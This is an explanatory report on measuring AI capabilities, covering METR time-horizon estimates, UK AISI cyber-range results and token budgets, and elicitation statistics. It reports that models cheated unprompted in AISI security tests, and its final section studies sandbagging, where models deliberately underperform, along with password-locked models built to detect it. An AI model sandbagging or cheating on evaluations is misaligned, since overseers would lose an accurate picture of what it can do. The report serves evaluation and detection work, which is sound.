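GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each of Holland's two readings of a 50% chance therefore applies to some of the tasks, and retrying would help only on those with mixed results. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of the mixed tasks, two attempts at a randomly chosen task would both succeed 42% of the time, compared with 25% if it had a 50% chance on every task.

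The curve can't show whether a model fails consistently on some tasks or occasionally on all of them, because two models with the same weighted average success rate at every task length get the same h and β. An 80% horizon of one hour could therefore come from a model that always solves four out of five one-hour tasks and never solves the fifth, or from one that fails one attempt in five on each task.

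### How easy tasks changed Claude Opus 4.6's score

When METR wrote its March note, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured 50% horizon, at about 12 hours. The note shows that this number depended partly on the model's failures at tasks that take people only a few minutes.

A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood, the measure of fit, as much as ten results on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. These failures therefore flatten the fitted curve. A flatter curve starts to fall at shorter task lengths but falls more slowly, which tends to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% horizon.

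METR measured the effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours, and β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. A model that did better on the short tasks and no worse on the others would therefore have received a lower headline score.

The short-task failures are real, and users would want to know about them, but they are poor evidence about 12-hour tasks. They affected that end of the curve only because METR had so little data there, with no task in the collection longer than 30 hours. For models with shorter horizons, the same change made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon.

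A mistake in METR's software had an effect in the same direction. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which flattened every curve. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that an occasional failure on an easy task affects the fit less. Another estimates the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length, without assuming an overall shape. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most methods gave recent models a shorter 50% horizon than the published figure, and often a longer 80% horizon.

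### One slope for every model

METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to a model's remaining results and predicting how the model would do on the missing family. The version that gave all models the same slope and let only h vary made the best predictions. It beat the standard version, which estimates a separate slope for each model, on both of METR's error measures.

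If all models have the same slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. METR's figures imply that, with the common slope, Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons are about 8.4 hours and 1.6 hours, a ratio of about five to one. Ranking models by either horizon would give the same order, so the 80% horizon would add no information about how reliable a particular model is.

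The models may still differ in reliability, but with only 228 tasks, the error in estimating a separate slope for each model may outweigh any real differences. A flatter curve isn't enough to conclude that one model is less dependable than another, because the difference may come from chance or from a few failures on trivial tasks. Because METR repeats its attempts, evaluators can compare reliability more directly by the share of tasks of a given length that each model solves every time.

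### A few tasks and uncertain human times

About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which the previous model, Opus 4.5, never completed successfully.

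Memorised answers don't seem to explain the result. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks gave no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks. METR suspects that the result just illustrates how much a handful of tasks can move the horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

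That interval leaves out the considerable errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times are more likely to be overestimates, so the errors tend to inflate the longest 50% horizons. Treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

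METR also added extra random errors to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons with no errors. The result suggests that correcting for the errors would cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%. This estimate is very rough because adding errors sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

Another problem with the human times is that METR averages only successful attempts, which may make the horizons too short. A task that most people fail can look as quick as one that nearly everyone finishes. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28–47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how long a task a given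 model can do.

### The dispute over "typical" and "marginal" horizons

A forum post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons overstate what models can do by about a factor of ten. The post refits the data with a statistical model in which each task's difficulty can vary around the level predicted by its length. This allows two definitions of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a randomly chosen task of that length. Someone who gives an agent a task without knowing how hard it will be needs the marginal horizon.

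Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1. A third of the tasks of each length are average for that length, a third are as hard as average tasks eight times longer, and a third are as easy as average tasks eight times shorter. The model's chances are then:

| Task length | Easy third | Average third | Hard third | Random task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 89% | 50% | 11% | 50% |
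| 3 hours | 97% | 80% | 33% | 70% |
| 1.4 hours | 99% | 90% | 52% | 80% |

The typical 80% horizon is three hours, but the marginal one is 1.4 hours. The model already solves most three-hour tasks of average difficulty, so easier tasks of that length can't raise its average success rate much, while harder ones lower it a lot. At 50%, the easy and hard tasks balance, so the two definitions agree.

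The critic found a much wider gap between the typical and marginal horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the typical 80% horizon was about 21 minutes and the marginal one about 0.8 minutes. METR had published 15 minutes, which the critic took to be roughly a typical horizon and therefore far too optimistic for a random task.

A METR researcher replied that the method is closer to the marginal definition. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, so it can't produce a typical horizon. It fits the curve to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones. In the invented example, a single curve that crosses 50% at 12 hours and 80% at 1.4 hours has a slope of about 0.64, even though the model's slope is 1 on tasks of any one kind. The spread in difficulty flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon, which is another reason not to treat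 the slope as a property of the model alone.

The critic conceded that METR's figures were not typical horizons but doubted that they were marginal ones, because a true marginal horizon requires averaging explicitly over the spread in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR replied that the claim was only that METR's method is closer to marginal than to typical.

METR has the stronger argument here. If the tasks are a fair sample, the success rate across all tasks of about one hour estimates the chance of success on a random one-hour task. The only remaining source of error is then the assumed shape of the curve, which seems to have had little effect for Opus 4.6. METR's figures imply that a method that tracks the local success rate without assuming an overall shape gives an 80% horizon of about 1.1 hours, compared with 1.2 for the standard curve. An overstatement by a factor of ten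 would have shown up in that comparison.

The true marginal horizon is still unsettled. For what was apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the critic estimated about 5 minutes and METR estimated 42. The statistician's separate Bayesian model, which also used the marginal definition, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician guessed that this model and the critic's differ in how they handle tasks that no person has timed. The critic included those tasks when estimating the spread in difficulty, so a researcher's bad guess about a task's length looks like an unusually hard or easy task. The statistician measured the spread only on tasks with human timings, but said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had them. The critic thinks estimates of 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

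In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) let data from 228 tasks and 26 models determine how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. A model's success rate is therefore nearly the same on 5-minute tasks as on 25-minute ones, and a tiny change in the estimated rate can move an 80% horizon from one end of the 2-to-30-minute range to the other. This may explain part of the disagreement. Fithian also concludes that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

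The dispute matters less for forecasts than for a company deciding today whether to give an agent half-hour jobs or five-minute ones. The critic estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's, and at that rate models close a tenfold gap in time horizon in about 14 months.

### Models that outgrow the tasks

By May 2026 METR had added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, then unreleased, 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR reported that it could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

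Extrapolating from a fitted curve does not replace testing on harder tasks. Suppose a model solves 90% of tasks that take a person 20 hours, and the evaluator has no longer tasks. The formula gives a 50% horizon of about 125 hours if the slope is 1.2, but nearly 780 hours if it is 0.6. The slope, and therefore the estimated horizon, would depend largely on the results on shorter tasks.

METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the trend from earlier models and some information from Anthropic. It had also seen the model occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise.

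METR's later tests gave more weight to work of that kind. METR (2026) used only five tasks to examine Claude Opus 5.5 in September. One was a restricted version of an AI research and development contest, and another was a set of conceptual arguments that people had already rated.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its next round of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task collection includes much longer tasks and open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The doubling time in METR's original work was seven months.

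The horizons are longer, but the human times behind them are less certain because most of the times in the new collection are estimates. A month before the update, Fithian recommended that readers interpret any horizon alongside plots that test whether human time is a good guide to difficulty for AI, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. The update includes an appendix of diagnostics for the horizons.

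Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal is slightly more positive, reporting that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

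Judgement tasks fit awkwardly into the time-horizon method. The method needs a pass or a fail, but the quality of a proposed evaluation is a matter of degree, so a small change in the pass mark could decide whether a borderline design succeeds. Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty here. A person can probably score a short argument in minutes, so if a model handles week-long programming projects but scores arguments worse than people do, no single horizon covers both. METR has only a few judgement tasks so far, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

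Ordinary office work seems to fall between the two kinds of task. OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse on jobs its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from METR's chart. At 80% success, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The projected horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

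Naam's projected horizons are converted from the models' scores on the Epoch index, not measured by METR, so they carry the errors of both methods. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible requests. If more than a fifth of the jobs at every length can't be done as stated, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon, though its 50% horizon could still be long. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, which employees' requests often lack. The requests may therefore account for part of the gap, but a company that wants to delegate them still has to plan around the lower figure.

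## British cyber tests: bigger budgets and tasks never solved

A model's measured time horizon can grow with its token budget. Some of the clearest evidence of how much budgets matter comes from computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

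### Three successes, then six

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the range. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. An evaluator who saw only Mythos Preview's seven failures would have had little reason to expect that it could complete the range.

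The AI Security Institute (AISI) later reported 6 successes in 10 attempts. The token limit was still 100 million, so a larger budget can't explain the higher count. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that it had received a newer checkpoint, meaning a later version of the same model, which it used for these attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the two checkpoints in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

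The two counts alone are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. The 95% confidence intervals for the success probability overlap a great deal, running from about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the second. By Fisher's exact test, chance would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly between two groups of ten attempts about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes in its ten attempts to reach the usual 5% threshold. An evaluator would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

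A second range, Cooling Tower, adds some support for a real improvement. It simulates a network that includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first checkpoint never completed it, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first also had ten attempts, chance would produce a difference this large about 21% of the time, so this result is weak evidence on its own too. The first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it handles industrial equipment.

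Three successes show that the first checkpoint could complete The Last Ones, because a model doesn't get through 32 steps by luck, but they are far too few to show how often it would do so. If the success probability is 30%, an attacker who makes three attempts has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once, but the confidence interval for that chance runs from 19% to 96%. Even the newer checkpoint's six successes are compatible with a success probability well below 50%.

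Neither result shows that the model could attack a well-defended company. The range has no defenders, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Comparisons between models need the same care. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later post gives 3 of 10. Even if the later figure came from a new set of attempts, the difference would hardly matter. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with an American government centre, states that the best models had reached 6 and 7 successes in 10 by July, while Kimi K3 managed 1. The difference between 1 and 7 is hard to attribute to chance (exact test, p = 0.02), though 6 and 7 are practically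 the same result. The average number of steps, which also reflects failed attempts, supports the same conclusion, at 17 for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

### How much a token limit hides

The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model could finish the cyber test The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If an evaluator had set a limit of 10 million tokens and seen a thousand attempts fail, the standard calculation would put the success probability below 0.3%. That estimate would be right for the 10-million-token limit but would badly understate what the model can do. The difference is an elicitation gap, which a larger budget is enough to reveal in this case.

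The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, had measured this effect on shorter tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the experiment, in which each organisation tested models released up to November 2025 on some of its private security tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Its software summarised older parts of the record as an attempt grew, so that the model could keep working after filling its context window, the amount of text it can read at once.

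About 8% of AISI's tasks had no successful attempts until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate increased by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

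Even with the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular suggests choosing a limit by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the limit is too low for most attempts to succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The limit that minimizes this cost is the cheapest way to get successes on a given set of tasks, but it doesn't show the most the model can do, because harder tasks may become solvable only at higher budgets.

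McFadyen and colleagues checked whether the effect extends beyond security. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, software reported whether each submitted answer was correct, while in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, though another language model ended the attempt if the model being tested kept repeating itself. An attempt normally counted as a success if any submitted answer was right.

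| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
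| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it rests on twelve problems. The gains on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets there. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%.

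Larger budgets more clearly failed to help on HealthBench, where all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack. Models giving medical advice in this test had no such check and often replaced a good answer with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues also say that the automatic grader may have missed improvements, or that another scaffold might have produced them.

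The paper also uses AISI's data on 71 short security tasks and on The Last Ones. On the short tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

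Their definition of levelling off is strict for this test, because even one extra step in one attempt during the second half of the budget would have counted as continued growth. So the newer checkpoint's failed attempts had apparently made no further progress for at least 50 million tokens, and a somewhat higher limit would probably not have helped. Starting again might have, since other attempts by the same model succeeded.

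### Horizons that move with the budget

Token limits also change time horizons. AISI estimates that, on its short security tasks, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best current models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Two evaluators who use the same tasks and models could therefore disagree about the speed of progress because they chose different token limits.

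A fixed token limit tends to hurt long tasks most. Across AISI's security tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any model used to solve a task rose roughly in line with the time the task takes a person. The Last Ones, which takes a person 20 hours, needs at least 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour. At that rate, a limit of 2.5 million tokens would run out on tasks that take a person longer than about an hour and 40 minutes.

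Results on individual tasks differ widely from this rate. AISI's suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed all six on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

These results also show that the suite is a poor measure of the best models. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. AISI keeps the 2.5-million limit for comparisons over time partly because, without it, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons. The low limit lets AISI follow a trend but understates what the models can do.

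McFadyen and colleagues also separated two ways newer models improve. They called a task unlocked if a model solved it in at least two of five attempts, and measured reliability as the share of attempts at unlocked tasks that succeeded. Newer models unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks analyzed, including the short security tasks, and were more reliable on all except HealthBench.

The two measures overlap, however, because a task counts as unlocked only after two successes. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has only a 47% chance of unlocking it in five attempts, and at 10% the chance is 8%. Older models may therefore have been able to solve some of the tasks that newer models unlocked, but only occasionally. The rule guards against flukes, but it makes some gains in reliability look like gains in reach.

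### Prompts, tools and a protocol for testing them

Older research on elicitation dealt mainly with cheaper kinds of help. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques ranging from better prompts and web browsers to fine-tuning (a small amount of further training). To compare them, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

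These estimates came from published results on different tasks and describe the models of that time. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so an ordinary test already includes some of the gains that evaluators once had to add. The figures are still a useful warning that an evaluator who tests a model only with plain questions can be wrong by the equivalent of a whole model generation.

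The UK AI Security Institute's protocol for elicitation experiments, dated July 2025 on the institute's *Science of Evaluations* page, is meant to make such work more systematic. Under the protocol, researchers should first set a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a small pilot. They should fix gross failures, such as a model that can't use its tools, and then work through the prompting techniques that might help. They should also keep the tasks used to develop a technique separate from those used to test it, and report the techniques that didn't work as well as those that did.

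The last two rules matter because searching for a better prompt can produce a false improvement. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success whatever the prompt, and a researcher tries 20 prompts ten times each. There is a 62% chance that at least one prompt will succeed six or more times. If the researcher reports only that prompt, the success rate will seem to have at least doubled. Running the same prompt ten more times would usually reveal the mistake, because about three of the new attempts would succeed.

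### When every attempt fails

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success probability is about 26%, so its true success rate could still be one in five. Ruling out a success probability of 5% takes 59 failures in a row. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a price of about $85 for a 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, the 299 failed attempts needed to rule out a success probability of 1% would cost about $25,000 for a single task, and the result would still apply only to one setup.

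Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with stronger security and no route left open by its designers. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes out of 12 imply a success probability of at least 78%, again with 95% confidence, which is good evidence of reliability in that environment. Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, since AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped.

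Results on easier tasks don't always show how close a model is to solving a harder one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges in its FrontierCyber benchmark, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any in the top tier, Elite. Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the human labels are a poor measure of difficulty for AI, and an evaluator can't predict a success rate for Elite just by extrapolating from the lower tiers.

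In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate small success probabilities. The first divides a task into milestones. The evaluator starts the model at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, measures how often it succeeds there, and multiplies these success rates.

Suppose a task has five milestones and the model has a 50% chance at each. Its chance of completing the whole task is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and ten full attempts would all fail 73% of the time. If each milestone is a fifth of the work, ten attempts at every milestone take about as much work as ten full attempts. Multiplying the milestone success rates then estimates the chance of completing the whole task with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 from full attempts. Small improvements at each step also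 matter a lot in a long attack. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten, and 98.4% to finish six times in ten.

If the model fails every attempt at one milestone, the product is zero and the method doesn't give a useful estimate. An evaluator can instead use the upper limit on the chance of passing that milestone. With ten failures at that milestone and a 50% chance of passing each of the other four, the upper limit for the whole task is about 1.6%, before allowing for uncertainty about those four.

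Højmark and colleagues tested the method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) and found that it reduced random error but underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks, because it made restrictive assumptions about how a model would solve them. A model may solve a task without passing through the milestones. If it solves the task this way 10% of the time in the example above, its real chance of success is about 13%, four times the estimate. The method could also overestimate the success rate, because a model that starts at the fourth milestone doesn't have to deal with its own earlier mistakes.

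Even so, fresh starts can help explain why a model stalls. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI notes that such a result doesn't show whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If GLM-5.2 could complete that step from a fresh start, trouble sustaining a long plan would become a more likely explanation.

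In Phuong and colleagues' other method, the model proposes several next moves at each decision and a human expert picks the most promising one. The evaluator then lowers the model's estimated chance of success to account for this help. If the model succeeds after the expert has made three choices from ten proposals each, the estimated chance of success without the expert is 1/10³, or one in a thousand.

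This correction assumes that only the chosen proposal out of the ten would have worked. If four of the ten would have worked each time, the model's real chance of success is 0.4³, or 6.4%, which is 64 times the estimate. Højmark and colleagues found that the expert method underestimated success rates on all their tasks, and by more than the milestone method did. In a test of dangerous capabilities, underestimating is worse than overestimating. The experiments still show that the model can produce every move in a successful attack, even if it doesn't reliably choose the right ones.

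*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict behaviour that appears only after a company has released a model to millions of people. Every prompt has some probability of producing a given harmful output. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a sample of prompts rises predictably as the sample grows. For example, if it is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 100,000 among 1,000, a simple extrapolation gives one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. Their forecasts, which use a more careful model of the highest probabilities, worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the researchers had tested.

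For short outputs, software can calculate these tiny probabilities from the model's token probabilities, without sampling until a one-in-a-million event occurs. This method doesn't work for a cyber range, because an attempt may involve tens of millions of tokens and thousands of network responses, and many different sequences would count as success. The forecast also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. A new jailbreak or a much larger token budget could raise the probabilities in ways the sample did not indicate.

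### When help supplies the answer

With enough help, almost any model will succeed at almost any task, so evaluators need to distinguish eliciting a model's capability from doing the task for it. One approach is to consider how much information the help contains about the particular task. A larger token budget contains none, and neither does a general instruction to plan ahead. An expert who picks one of ten proposals supplies at most about 3.3 bits (log₂10).

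Three such choices supply up to ten bits, which is enough to specify any whole number from 0 to 999. An expert could therefore guide a model to the answer of an AIME problem without the model doing any mathematics. A working attack program may be thousands of characters long, so ten bits could specify only a tiny part of it and can leave nearly all the work to the model. The number of bits is only a rough guide to how much a hint helps, because a short hint can supply the one difficult idea in a task.

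Feedback on submitted answers is a borderline case because it is realistic for some tasks but not others. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points when software showed the models whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. Nobody answering a new research question has such software, so the higher score reflects unusual conditions. But a person attacking a network can usually see from its response whether the attack worked, so this feedback is part of the real task.

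A configuration error in Zero Energy also helped the models by giving them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but according to Thesis9, AISI treats the result as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. The perfect scores therefore show that the Astra models could take over the network from inside, but not whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

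The Decoder reports that models cheated in AISI's security tests without being prompted to, at rates from 7.8% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Cheating has little effect on an estimated success rate when a model succeeds most of the time. But if real successes occur in only 1% of attempts, cheating that works in another 2% would account for two thirds of the apparent successes. An evaluator who sees one success after a hundred failures should read that transcript before counting it.

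Further training is the hardest kind of help to classify because it can bring out an existing skill or teach a new one. To tell which, an evaluator can train the model on some security tasks and test it on others that need different solutions. If a few dozen examples greatly improve its results on the new tasks, the model probably had most of the skill already. If it needs thousands of examples and improves only on close copies of them, it is probably learning the solutions. As with other kinds of help, the evaluator can also check by giving a weaker model the same training.

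When assessing misuse, whether help elicits a capability or teaches it can matter less than who can provide that help. In its protocol, UK AISI encourages researchers to consider the skills, knowledge and computing power of different attackers. A criminal group that can afford a few hundred dollars per attempt can buy a larger token budget, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. A risk estimate should include the resulting gains, even if some come from teaching, but not gains from a hint that only the designer of a cyber range could write, because no attacker would have it.

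## Models built to hide what they can do

A larger token budget or a better prompt helps a model that is trying to do the task, but may not help one that deliberately fails. Such deliberate failure is called sandbagging, a term from competitive sport, where some players hide their strength to gain an advantage later.

Pass@k, latent-trait scores and time horizons all treat failures as due to chance or difficulty. Running more attempts averages out chance failures, but it doesn't remove the downward bias from deliberate ones. Suppose a model tries to succeed on a share q of its attempts, succeeds on those with probability p, and deliberately fails the rest. The evaluator then observes a success rate of pq. A rate of 30% fits a model that always tries and has a p of 30% just as well as one that tries a third of the time and has a p of 90%.

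When a model may be hiding what it can do, a working attack program is still evidence of capability, because the model can't fake one. But its failures are much weaker evidence of inability than they would otherwise be, since a model that fails on purpose every time gets the same results however capable it is.

### Scores below chance

Neuropsychologists have long faced a similar problem with patients who may be exaggerating an impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes their solution, the symptom validity test, which makes the patient choose between fixed answers. Someone who knows nothing and guesses on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right, and would score 12 or lower only about once in a thousand tests. A patient who scores that low has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them.

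When researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B chose option E or F 58% of the time. If the right answers are spread evenly over the positions, a model that picks a position without regard to the question scores at about chance. A score near chance therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging, though a score well below chance is strong evidence of it. Evaluators can also check whether a model favours certain positions, which is a warning sign whatever its score.

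### Checking elicitation against a known ability

An evaluator who suspects hidden ability can try to bring it out, but it is hard to know whether any remains hidden. If a new method raises a score from 20% to 50%, the model's full ability might be 50% or 90%. To test these methods, researchers need a model whose ability they already know.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced such an instrument. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to perform like a weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows the true ability. Researchers then try to raise the score without using the password and calculate

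share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 20% when locked and 60% with the password, a method that brings it to 50% has recovered three quarters of the hidden performance.

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt doesn't count if it supplies the ability itself, as one containing a French–English dictionary would in a translation test. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know which prompt works.

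The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers fine-tuned each locked model on correct answers from another source. On the three tasks with written answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single letter carries less information than a full solution. With enough demonstrations, the models scored nearly as well as they did with the password on every task except explaining mistakes. The demonstrations probably caused that gap, since training on answers in the model's own hidden style closed it.

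The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked models outperformed that model but often stayed far below their true ability, no matter how many demonstrations they received. This is a problem for evaluators of the strongest models, because there may be nobody who can write answers as good as those the models can produce.

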